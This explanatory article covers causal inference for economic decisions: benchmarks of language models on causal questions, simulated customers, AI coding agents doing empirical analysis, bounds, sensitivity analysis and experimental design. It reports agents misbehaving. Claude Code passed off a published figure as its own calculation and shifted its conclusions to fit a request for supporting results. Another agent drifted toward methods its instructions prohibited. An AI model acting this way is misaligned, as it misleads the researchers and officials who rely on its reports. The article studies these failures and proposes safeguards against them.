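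Accuracy varied widely between models. On the pairs where the studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 13.7 percent for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. None of the 19 models was among the strongest available in December 2026, so 44 percent is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The task is also hard for people. In a tiny sample, three economists answered ten questions each and scored 47.2 percent on the pairs where the studies disagreed, compared with 36.3 percent for the commercial models on the same questions.

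Even a perfect score would not be enough to settle most economic decisions, because the benchmark covers only the direction of an effect. The owner of the invented hotel also needed to know how large the effect was on busy nights and on quiet nights.

### Which way the mistakes lean

Economists with different politics often expect different effects. Someone who favours free markets may expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours government intervention may expect no reduction. Most of the same team examined such cases in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). They used four language models to predict what each side would expect, and identified 1,056 findings in the EconCausal collection on which the two sides would disagree.

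In 878 of these cases, the published finding matched what one side expected. Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the finding favoured intervention. Average accuracy was 70.3 percent for findings that favoured intervention and 59.8 percent for findings that favoured markets. The gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the questions by topic and difficulty.

A gap of this size could arise without much ideological leaning, because 57.7 percent of the 878 findings favoured intervention. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gives 577 pro-intervention answers and 423 pro-market ones, matching the split in the findings. If it gets 60 percent of the 423 pro-market findings right, it gives the pro-intervention answer to the other 169. Only 408 of its 577 pro-intervention answers can then be correct, so its accuracy on the pro-intervention findings is 71 percent.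 Matching the questions by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't change how the models answered.

The wrong answers are a better guide, since in this example they split evenly between the two sides. In the actual test, wrong answers that favoured intervention outnumbered those that favoured markets by 2.3 percent of all errors for commercial models and 7.3 percent for open ones. The lean is real but modest on average. It may be larger on particular subjects, since the accuracy gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and only 1.0 for trade. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the pro-market findings.

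### Customers made up by a prompt

Several firms now sell market research that uses language models to simulate customers. A company can ask thousands of simulated shoppers whether they would buy a product at different prices. This resembles a cheap randomised experiment, but *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that the method can reintroduce the confounding that an experiment is supposed to remove.

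They chose 40 popular grocery products and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the usual price. Each prompt mentioned one price and said nothing about an experiment, as is normal in experiments with people. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt left out. When the stated price was higher, the model's answers gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiration date.

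These guesses are reasonable, since in real shops competing products often become expensive together and food that is about to expire is discounted. But they make the simulated experiment change several things at once. As in the earlier example of two competing sellers, a price increase loses far fewer sales when the rival's price rises too, so if a simulated customer assumes that it has risen, the simulation understates the lost sales. In the notation of causal inference, the prompt elicits an estimate of E[Y | price = p], when the company needs E[Y | do(price = p)].

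In an experiment with real shoppers, assigning prices at random keeps them from varying systematically with shoppers' income, habits or last purchase. Those traits exist before the researcher picks a price, so the price can't change them. A simulated shopper's traits are generated from a prompt that includes the price, so changing the price can change those traits too.

Gui and Toubia surveyed about 1,000 Americans on the same products, with prices drawn at random. The real respondents became steadily less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated respondents became more willing at first and then less willing, even when the price of zero was excluded. A company that relied on the simulation would think it could sell more of a heavily discounted product by raising the price.

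One remedy is to specify more about the customer. The researchers created 500 personas for each product, with details such as age and income, which improved the results but did not fix them. Adding detail can also create a new problem, because a prompt that gives the price of a competing product makes the simulated customer consider it, whereas a real shopper may never look.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, for example that the price was drawn at random. A random price gives no information about the competing product, so a model that takes the instruction into account should not change its other assumptions. The coin-toss test for conditional forecasts works in the same way. Studies of people normally conceal the design, because participants who know what is being tested may change their behaviour to suit it. Gui and Toubia report, however, that revealing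 the design improved the predictions of every model they tried, including newer reasoning models. It also made models that had received extra training on relevant data less sensitive to irrelevant material in that data.

Their benchmark was a survey, so it doesn't show how well simulated customers match what people do with their own money. The other comparisons they cite had mixed results. Across 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were too large. Across 11 experiments in behavioural economics, simulations reproduced only about half of the effects. If every predicted effect is twice the true size, a company can still use the predictions to decide which of ten slogans to test on real customers, but not to work out whether a price cut would pay for itself.

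### From a question to a research design

A language model can also choose a research design and write the code to estimate an effect from real data, as an analyst would. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions, giving it a dataset, a description of the variables and Python. It chose the right type of design, such as difference-in-differences or an instrumental variable, for 81.0 percent of the questions, but got the whole design right, including the treatment, the controls and the exact effect to estimate, for only 37.9 percent.

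The second figure understates the model's performance. In 28 of the 108 failures, the model used a term economists use for the effect at a threshold, but the answer key used a different one. Another 24 came from a single textbook dataset on home visits to young children, which the model treated as a randomised trial. The original programme was randomised, but the version of the data in such exercises usually leaves out some of the treated children to create confounding. Despite these errors, 83.3 percent of the model's estimates fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the reference estimate, and only about 1 percent were significant in the wrong direction.

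Other failures were more serious. One study examined how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles. Parents who keep having children until they get a boy or a girl may differ from other parents, so the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. The model did not use this instrument and only adjusted for other characteristics. In 42 cases, the model left out controls that the design needed. For questions that required an instrument, the typical estimate was off by 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for difference-in-differences.

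All the papers in this test come from political science, and each question has only one accepted answer. In *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), models had to design studies of 744 real policies without seeing any data. The best, GPT-5.1, chose the same type of statistical model as the published study 49.3 percent of the time. Several designs are often defensible, so some of its other choices may also have been reasonable.

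### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

Analysts notice when a program crashes, but they may miss errors in one that runs. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, measured how often programs run but still fail by giving seven language models 100 simulated datasets, each with a reference estimate. Of the 700 programs the models wrote, 426 ran, and 15.5 percent of those failed because they gave no usable estimate or missed the reference by more than half its size. If estimates had to be within 10 percent of the reference, 27.2 percent would have failed.

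Asking several models doesn't reliably catch such errors. In an early version of the test, models from two companies analysed a regression discontinuity and made the same mistake about which data to include. Both returned an estimate of 5.075, when the reference value was 1.428.

In a second experiment, nine models read summaries of 23 published studies and chose a design for each before seeing any data. They then wrote a program to analyze simulated data built to match the study. They recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0 percent of cases. When the researchers gave the models the correct design and technical details, such as how to calculate the standard error, this rose to 51.5 percent. So a large share of the failures came from the design and its details. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from programs that didn't run. When the programs for both the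 model's own design and the correct one ran, the correct design led to the right answer 98.5 percent of the time.

The 15.0 percent success rate is weak evidence of what a well-equipped analyst could get from AI. Each model wrote its program in one attempt, without seeing error messages or fixing mistakes, and a limit on output length cut some programs short. The models were those available between March and August 2026, including older ones such as GPT-4o, none of whose programs ran. Claude models also helped to build the correct designs, which may have favoured the two Claude models in the test. Without those two, the success rate rose from 9.3 to 39.4 percent when models were shown the correct design. When the researchers later added two pairs with every convention fixed in advance, only the Claude models gained from seeing the correct design.

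Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the errors and try again, do much better on the simpler task of reproducing published results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two of them the data and code from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced the right result in 93.4 percent of 221 tasks and OpenAI's Codex in 62.1 percent. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When the agents could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3 percent, because it tended to report the published number as if it had calculated it.

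### Forty runs on immigration

Reproducing a result is easier than deciding how to analyze the data in the first place. When 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, using the newer models Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5.

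The agents chose different methods. Codex's choices varied about as much as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried about 53 analyses per run, compared with about 16 per human team. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. More than half of the confidence intervals included zero for both agents and for the human teams.

The researchers then changed the instructions. Telling the agents to take the view of a researcher opposed to immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Asking for results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, which declared the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of runs, up from 10 percent. Its estimates hardly changed, so the shift in its conclusions mostly reflected the instruction. A careful analyst would state in advance what counts as support, for example that at least four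 of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. Under the new instruction, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule rather than relax it.

The comparison covers only one question and one dataset, and the agents could search the web, where the human teams' results are public. Agreement with those teams doesn't establish the effect of immigration, because the teams used observational data. Many analyses can agree on a wrong answer when they all omit the same confounder, as LaLonde's job-training comparisons showed.

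In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) examined why AI analysts reach different answers by having 150 Claude Code agents study how trading in a large American share fund changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume differed widely, with a gap of 10.7 percentage points between the upper and lower quartiles. Almost all of this gap arose because some agents counted shares and others counted dollars. Among agents that used the same measure, the gap was no more than 0.25 points. Both answers can be correct, because if the number of shares traded falls by 2 percent a year while the price rises by 12 percent, the dollar value grows by about 10 percent.

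Having the agents review one another's reports left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing them the five highest-rated reports removed much of it, but mainly because they copied those reports. A company that asks ten agents for an estimate and lets them confer could therefore treat their agreement as confirmation when they had only copied one another. These questions were about trends, and a causal question would also require choosing what to control for and whom to compare.

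Gao and Xiao also used the disagreement to test published results. They had agents list the defensible ways to analyse each of ten published studies, reject those that broke statistical rules and run the rest. In nine of the ten, most of these analyses found an effect in the same direction as the main published one. In eight, fewer than half found an effect that was both in that direction and statistically significant. The analyses cost tens of dollars per paper, whereas the human project that inspired the study took the equivalent of 27 years of work. An agent decided which analyses were valid, so its judgement needs checking. Even a result that holds in every analysis of the same records can still be confounded.

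### Searching until something works

Automated analysis also makes it easier to try hundreds of versions and report the best one. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) used Claude Code to search for a better way to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Claude Code made 661 attempts across three separate searches. On the data used for the searches, the best rule from each had errors 14, 49 and 19 percent smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts.

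Shin then tested the three rules once on data from 2017 to 2025, which the agent had never had access to. Two of them still beat the simple average, by about 6 and 19 percent, but the third did 9 percent worse. As safeguards, Shin proposes a scoring program that the agent can't edit, a log of every attempt and a single final test on new data. The log mattered because the searches drifted towards combining the method with others. The instructions prohibited this, but also encouraged radical ideas when progress stalled.

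These safeguards work well for forecasts of economic growth because the forecasts can eventually be checked against actual growth. The true effect of a price or a training scheme never appears in the records, so an agent's estimate of it can't be scored in the same way. A misleading pattern in a hotel's records can pass a final test on next year's data if the same manager still sets the prices. Readers could at least use a log to see how many analyses the agent tried, but testing the effect itself would take an experiment.

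### What economic advisers say

In October 2026 the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 of the council's staff. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) reports his view that AI analysis is more factually reliable than any human's if separate agents check the facts. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman writes that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 staff once did. The ten would still attend meetings, brief the president and argue with other economists about the results.

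Other economists disagreed, mostly about what such staff are for. In *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, says its work must fit what a particular White House needs to know. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asks where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that they increased demand for economists, because each could do more.

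Checking facts doesn't settle whether a causal claim is right. A fact-checking agent could confirm every figure in the invented hotel's records, and the owner could still draw the wrong conclusion about prices. The tests of AI analysts suggest looking for this kind of error, in the choice of comparison rather than in the arithmetic. Furman's case is strongest for routine tracking and summarising of data, which was much of what junior staff did.

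Sahm raised another objection in a Bloomberg column. According to *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, she argued that the council's most valuable work is stopping bad ideas, and that people point these out while AI models tend not to. Her example was a 1960s memo by the economist Kenneth Arrow against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. The immigration experiment gives her argument some support. An official who has already chosen a policy may well ask for evidence in its favour, and that kind of request changed Claude Code's conclusions. But the same agent reached cautious conclusions when asked a neutral question, so the advice depends on how the official words the question as well as on the choice of adviser.

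### Turning a link into a cause

Far more people will use AI to summarise research than to carry it out. Suppose a study finds that customers who use a budgeting app miss fewer loan payments. The reason may be that careful people are more likely to download it. If an AI summary says the app reduces missed payments, a bank may pay for an app that has no effect.

Researchers often describe correlations in causal language, even without AI. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* examined 194,631 social science articles based on data from a single point in time. It found causal language in 46 percent of them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*. In an experiment with 1,105 readers, many took such wording as evidence of cause and effect. Fewer did so when the abstract used the word "association" or similar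 terms, or included the type of study.

The team then had five language models summarise 100 articles each. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), the summaries could remove cautious wording and add causal claims to articles that had made none. Asking the models to be cautious reduced the problem, and with some prompts the summaries overstated causation less often than the original abstracts did. AI also made the survey of nearly 200,000 articles possible.

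Asking a chatbot to be accurate may not be enough. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 chatbot summaries. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to generalize a study's findings too broadly, and asking for accuracy made this worse. This fault differs from confusing correlation with causation, since a summary can apply a result to too many people without turning a correlation into a cause. Still, instead of asking for an accurate summary, a user would probably do better to ask whether the study assigned the treatment at random and what else could explain the result.

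Language models learn from published research, so overstated abstracts can also affect people who never ask for a summary. The reply to the "causal parrots" argument was that text records what happened when people intervened. But text also records many associations that researchers described as effects, and a model that repeats one of these will word it as confidently as the result of an experiment.

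## How should one decide when the effect is uncertain?

A government that can't run a trial, or can't wait for its results, still has to decide whether to pay for a training course. Decision-makers usually pick the best single estimate of the effect and act as if it were true, which Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls as-if optimisation. He argues that they should instead judge a decision rule by how well it does in every situation they consider possible, including those where the estimate is wrong.

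### What the records leave open

Suppose 40 percent of jobseekers take a course. Of those who take it, 60 percent find work, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. This simple comparison suggests that the course raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points.

If everyone had taken the course, the employment rate would have been 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × q, where q is the share of non-takers who would have found work with the course. Nobody observed q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate would have been between 0.24 and 0.84. By the same reasoning, if nobody had taken the course, the rate would have been between 0.30 and 0.70. The average effect therefore lies between 0.24 − 0.70 = −0.46 and 0.84 − 0.30 = +0.54.

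Economists call these limits Manski's bounds, after a 1990 paper. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that they require no assumptions about who gets the treatment or about hidden confounders, but they do assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried similar worst-case limits in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. Manski's bounds become more useful when the analyst adds assumptions one at a time.

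| Added assumption | Range of the average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −46 to 54 |
| Vouchers for the course went to a random half of jobseekers | −24 to 36 |
| The course never stops anyone finding work | 0 to 54 |
| Takers would do at least as well as non-takers, with or without the course | −46 to 10 |
| The course never hurts, and takers would do at least as well either way | 0 to 10 |
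| The two groups' employment rates would differ by at most 5 points if both took the course or neither did | 5 to 15 |
| Unconfoundedness | 10 |

The voucher row shows a hypothetical case in which 60 percent of people with a voucher and 20 percent of people without one took the course, with the same employment rates among takers and non-takers as before. If vouchers affect employment only through the course, both halves would have the same employment rate if everyone took the course. Data from the half with vouchers limit that rate to between 36 and 76 percent, while data from the other half limit it only to between 12 and 92 percent. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general formula, which uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

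The other assumptions can fail too. A course can keep people out of work by taking up time they would have spent applying for jobs, and caseworkers may send the people with the worst prospects. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) restate what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. They see no sign that AI systems based on machine learning will outperform people at choosing credible assumptions. They are right that computing cannot recover outcomes nobody observed, but an AI system might still become good at judging assumptions, or at finding data that makes one unnecessary.

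### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher starts with an estimate that relies on unconfoundedness and works out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn it. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure that strength with two numbers. R_T is the share of the variation in treatment that the confounder explains, after accounting for the measured characteristics. R_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains among people with the same treatment and characteristics. The bias in a linear regression is then at most

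S × √(R_Y × R_T / (1 − R_T))

where S is the remaining spread of the outcome divided by that of the treatment. The robustness value is the level that both shares must reach for the bias to cancel the whole estimate.

The robustness value for the training course is about 9.4 percent. A trait that half of jobseekers have would be strong enough to explain the whole difference in employment if 55 percent of people with it and 25 percent of people without it took the course, and if 70 percent of people with it and 38 percent of people without it found work, whether or not they were trained. The course would then have no effect, but the records would still show that 60 percent of people who took it and 50 percent of those who didn't found work.

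To judge whether such a confounder is plausible, Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with measured characteristics. Their example is a study of Darfur in which people injured in attacks were more favourable to peace. The robustness value was 13.9 percent. Within a village, the attackers knew little about their victims except their sex, so sex probably influenced who was hurt more than a hidden factor did. A confounder as strong as sex would still leave 77 percent of the estimated effect.

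*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to double machine learning and other flexible estimators, and applies it to 401(k) retirement plans. Workers eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other people, and about $9,000 more after adjustment for income and other characteristics. But the data don't describe the employers, and a firm that offers a plan may also contribute to workers' savings. In the paper's scenario, such differences explain 4 percent of the remaining variation in assets and 3 percent of that in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, which would still leave an effect of at least $4,808 before accounting for sampling error.

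A confounder as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. The researchers argue that no feature of an employer is likely to matter as much as income when people choose jobs. This is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on it.

Imbens and Xu tried the method on LaLonde's job-training data, using comparison groups from the CPS and PSID surveys, trimmed to improve overlap. A confounder as strong as 1975 earnings would lower the CPS estimate only slightly, from about $1,900 to $1,871, but would turn the PSID estimate from a gain of about $2,500 into a loss of $271. The experiment had shown a gain of $1,794, so the analysis correctly cast doubt on the PSID estimate. But the CPS comparison had failed a placebo test, which suggests that an estimate can hold up in this analysis even when there are real differences between the groups.

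*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods of comparing missing characteristics with measured ones can give wrong answers about robustness when the two are correlated, as income and ambition presumably are. Even a rough sensitivity analysis is still better than none, but few researchers do one. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers in leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a way to identify an effect without a randomised experiment, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

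### Train everyone, nobody or 54 percent?

Someone who maximises expected value assigns a probability to each possible effect and acts on the weighted average. If every effect in the earlier range of −46 to 54 points is equally likely, the average is 4 points and, leaving aside the cost of the course, the government should train everyone. A pessimist who gives the worst case a 60 percent chance and the best case 40 percent expects a loss of 6 points and would train nobody.

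A government that doesn't want to assign probabilities could use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Employment could be as low as 24 percent if everyone trains and 30 percent if nobody does, so a government using this rule would also train nobody.

A third rule, minimax regret, picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Suppose the government trains a share z of jobseekers. If the true effect is 54 points, it should have trained everyone, and its regret is (1 − z) × 54. If the true effect is −46, it should have trained nobody, and its regret is z × 46. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at z = 0.54. Training 54 percent of jobseekers thus limits the worst regret to about 25 points of employment. With the narrower range from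 the vouchers, the government would train 60 percent, and the worst regret would be about 14 points.

Each rule has critics. The statistician James Berger considers the expected-value approach the correct one, but Manski replies that people often can't defend any particular set of probabilities, and that statisticians disagree about which to use by default. This objection is weaker when there are many trials of similar courses, because their results are a reasonable basis for the probabilities. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951, called maximin "ultrapessimistic", and Manski notes that under maximin the results of a trial may not affect the decision, however convincing they are.

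Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because removing an option the rule would not choose can change which of the others it chooses. Manski answers that this does no harm in itself, because when the rule has a single answer, no other option does at least as well in every possible situation. A more practical problem is that the rule gives full weight to extremes that hardly anyone believes. For example, the effect can be −46 only if the course would have left every non-taker jobless and every taker would have found work without it.

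Minimax regret can give strange results, as Manski's study of young offenders in Utah shows. Judges confined 11 percent of the offenders. Within two years, 23 percent of those confined had committed no new offence, compared with 41 percent of the rest. If the state must treat everyone alike and makes no assumptions, the minimax-regret choice is to confine them all, with a worst regret of 45 percentage points compared with 55 for confining none. This is because so few offenders were confined that confinement could, in principle, have worked extremely well for the others. The calculation also counts only reoffending and not the loss of liberty, which seems a good reason not to act on it.

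Laws or norms may also require equal treatment, which would rule out training only 54 percent of people. But when a government can treat only some people, it can choose them by lottery, which also serves as an experiment.

### Ways to run an experiment

A randomised trial is worth its cost only if the result could change the decision. Small effects are expensive to detect because they require large samples. Researchers need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in employment from 50 to 55 percent, and about 39,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

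Real trials also have missing data, as Dominitz and Manski emphasise. Suppose researchers lose track of a tenth of the trained group and a tenth of the untrained group. Among the people they can still track, 60 percent of the trained and 50 percent of the untrained are employed. With no assumption about the missing people, the effect of training on employment could be anywhere from −1 to 19 percentage points.

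When an organisation can't start a scheme everywhere at once, it can choose the order at random. In a staged roll-out, a third of job centres might start this year, a third next year and the rest the year after, and analysts compare the centres that have started with those still waiting. They shouldn't compare new centres with ones that started earlier. If the scheme raises the employment rate by 2 percentage points in its first year and by a total of 6 by its second, new centres gain 2 points while older ones gain another 4, and the scheme appears to reduce employment by 2 points. Once every centre has started, analysts have no waiting centres left to compare against when measuring longer-run effects.

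Bandit algorithms shift people towards the better option while the test is still running. Thompson sampling, a common method, assigns each new person to an option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If one advert sells to 5 percent of visitors and another to 4 percent, a fixed test that divides 10,000 visitors equally loses about 50 sales compared with always showing the better advert. A bandit that shows the worse advert to only 1,000 visitors loses about 10. But the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the worse advert's sales rate, so the standard error of the difference rises from about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

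Bandits can also reintroduce confounding. If the algorithm shows one advert more often in December, when everyone buys more, pooling all the weeks will make that advert look more effective than it is. Analysts can correct for this if they record the probability of each assignment. Bandits work better for outcomes that arrive within hours, such as clicks, than for slow ones, such as employment a year after a course.

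In a market, the treatment may have to cover everyone at once because people affect one another. Suppose a taxi app has enough cars for 90 rides an hour, and two equal groups of riders each request 60 rides and get 45. A discount for one group doubles its requests to 120, so that group gets 60 rides and the other gets 30. Comparing the groups suggests that the discount doubles the number of rides, but the total is still 90.

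A switchback experiment avoids this by turning the discount on and off for the whole city, in a random order, and comparing the periods. It would show 90 rides an hour with or without the discount. Its weakness is carry-over, since a discount at five o'clock changes where the cars are at six and may lead riders to wait for the next discount. Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. Switchbacks also can't measure slow responses, such as more drivers joining the app, so a company has to randomly assign the discount to whole cities and wait to measure those.

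The ethics of randomising depend on what people lose. A lottery is a fair way to allocate scarce training places, but deliberately giving some people an option that is probably worse is harder to defend. A lender that randomises interest rates charges some borrowers more for reasons unrelated to them. The South African lender described earlier weakened this objection by only lowering rates.

### Learning from other people's experiments

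Advertisers rarely test every campaign, partly because a trial means withholding ads from people who might buy. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) proposes using past experiments to predict the effects of untested campaigns. Each experiment is one training example, with the campaign's features as inputs and its measured effect as the outcome.

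The inputs can include figures from after the campaign, such as the number of sales that followed a click. These figures would be bad controls in an ordinary causal analysis because the ads affect them. They are acceptable here because the experiments have already measured the effects, which leaves only a prediction problem. Suppose experiments found that ads caused about 50 of every 100 sales that followed a click when campaigns sought new customers, but only 10 of every 100 when they targeted existing ones. An advertiser with 400 such sales from existing customers could estimate that the ads caused about 40 of them.

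Across 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms, the predictions explained 88 percent of the variation in effects per dollar among campaigns not used in training. A standard industry measure, which counts purchases within seven days of a click, explained 19 percent. The improvement was smaller when an advertiser had to judge whether a campaign was worth its cost. The predictions led to a different answer from the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 20 percent for the industry measure.

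The method needs many experiments, and it works better in some new settings than in others. With only 50 experiments, the share explained fell to 37 percent. For advertisers who were not in the training data, it was 72 percent. Using data from other industries to predict for travel companies lowered the share by 25 percentage points. Predicting across years lowered it by 21, so a platform would have to keep running experiments. The tested campaigns must also resemble the untested ones. If advertisers began designing campaigns to raise their predicted effect, the learned relation might no longer hold, as can happen with credit scores when applicants learn the scoring rule.

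### Short trials and long-run outcomes

Long-run results from an experiment arrive only after "long and potentially costly delays", as *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2021) notes. Observational records often already contain the long-run outcome, but estimates from them are confounded. In *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*, Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) use a short experiment to correct these estimates.

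Researchers wanted to know how small classes affect eighth-grade test scores in New York. Children there who had been in small classes scored lower than other children, by 0.087 in third grade and 0.183 in eighth grade. But in Project STAR, the Tennessee class-size experiment, small classes raised third-grade scores by 0.181. The researchers attribute the 0.268 difference between the two third-grade results to selection in New York, where schools may have put weaker pupils in smaller classes.

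If third-grade and eighth-grade scores have a straight-line relationship, the correction is

corrected effect = −0.183 + b × 0.268

where b is how much eighth-grade scores rise with third-grade scores among children in classes of the same size. If b were 0.8, for example, the corrected effect would be a gain of about 0.03. The researchers' own, more flexible methods also turned the negative estimate positive.

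The correction assumes that the hidden factors distorting the eighth-grade comparison are the same ones that distort the third-grade comparison. Athey and colleagues call this assumption latent unconfoundedness. It would fail if children from small classes were also more likely to get private tutoring from sixth grade onwards, because that difference wouldn't show up in third-grade scores. The method also assumes that small classes would work equally well in Tennessee and New York for children with the same recorded characteristics. They acknowledge that the data can't show whether the two third-grade results differ because of selection or because the children in the two places differ.

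Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) allows hidden confounders to affect both short-run and long-run outcomes. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) treats the choice of measurements as part of the experiment's design, so that researchers record the details needed to combine the results with existing long-run data. A government planning a short training trial could use this approach to decide what to ask participants.

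### When a correlation is enough to act on

Experiments and corrections take time, and delay has disadvantages too. Acting on a correlation can be reasonable if the action is cheap, easy to undo and unlikely to do serious harm in the meantime. Suppose an online shop notices that products with more photographs sell better, perhaps only because sellers take more trouble over popular products. Adding photographs costs 1,000 and would earn 20,000 if it worked, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 5 percent. The same correlation wouldn't justify spending 500,000 on a photography studio.

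Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices that it has failed. If the owner of the invented hotel had charged 200 every night for two weeks, that would have cost 1,700 a night in an average fortnight, or 23,800 in total, compared with the manager's pricing. The owner might have blamed the fall in revenue on a slow fortnight. Tossing a coin each night to choose between 100 and 200 would have cost about 1,200 a night, or 16,800 in total, and would also have given a first estimate of the price's effect.
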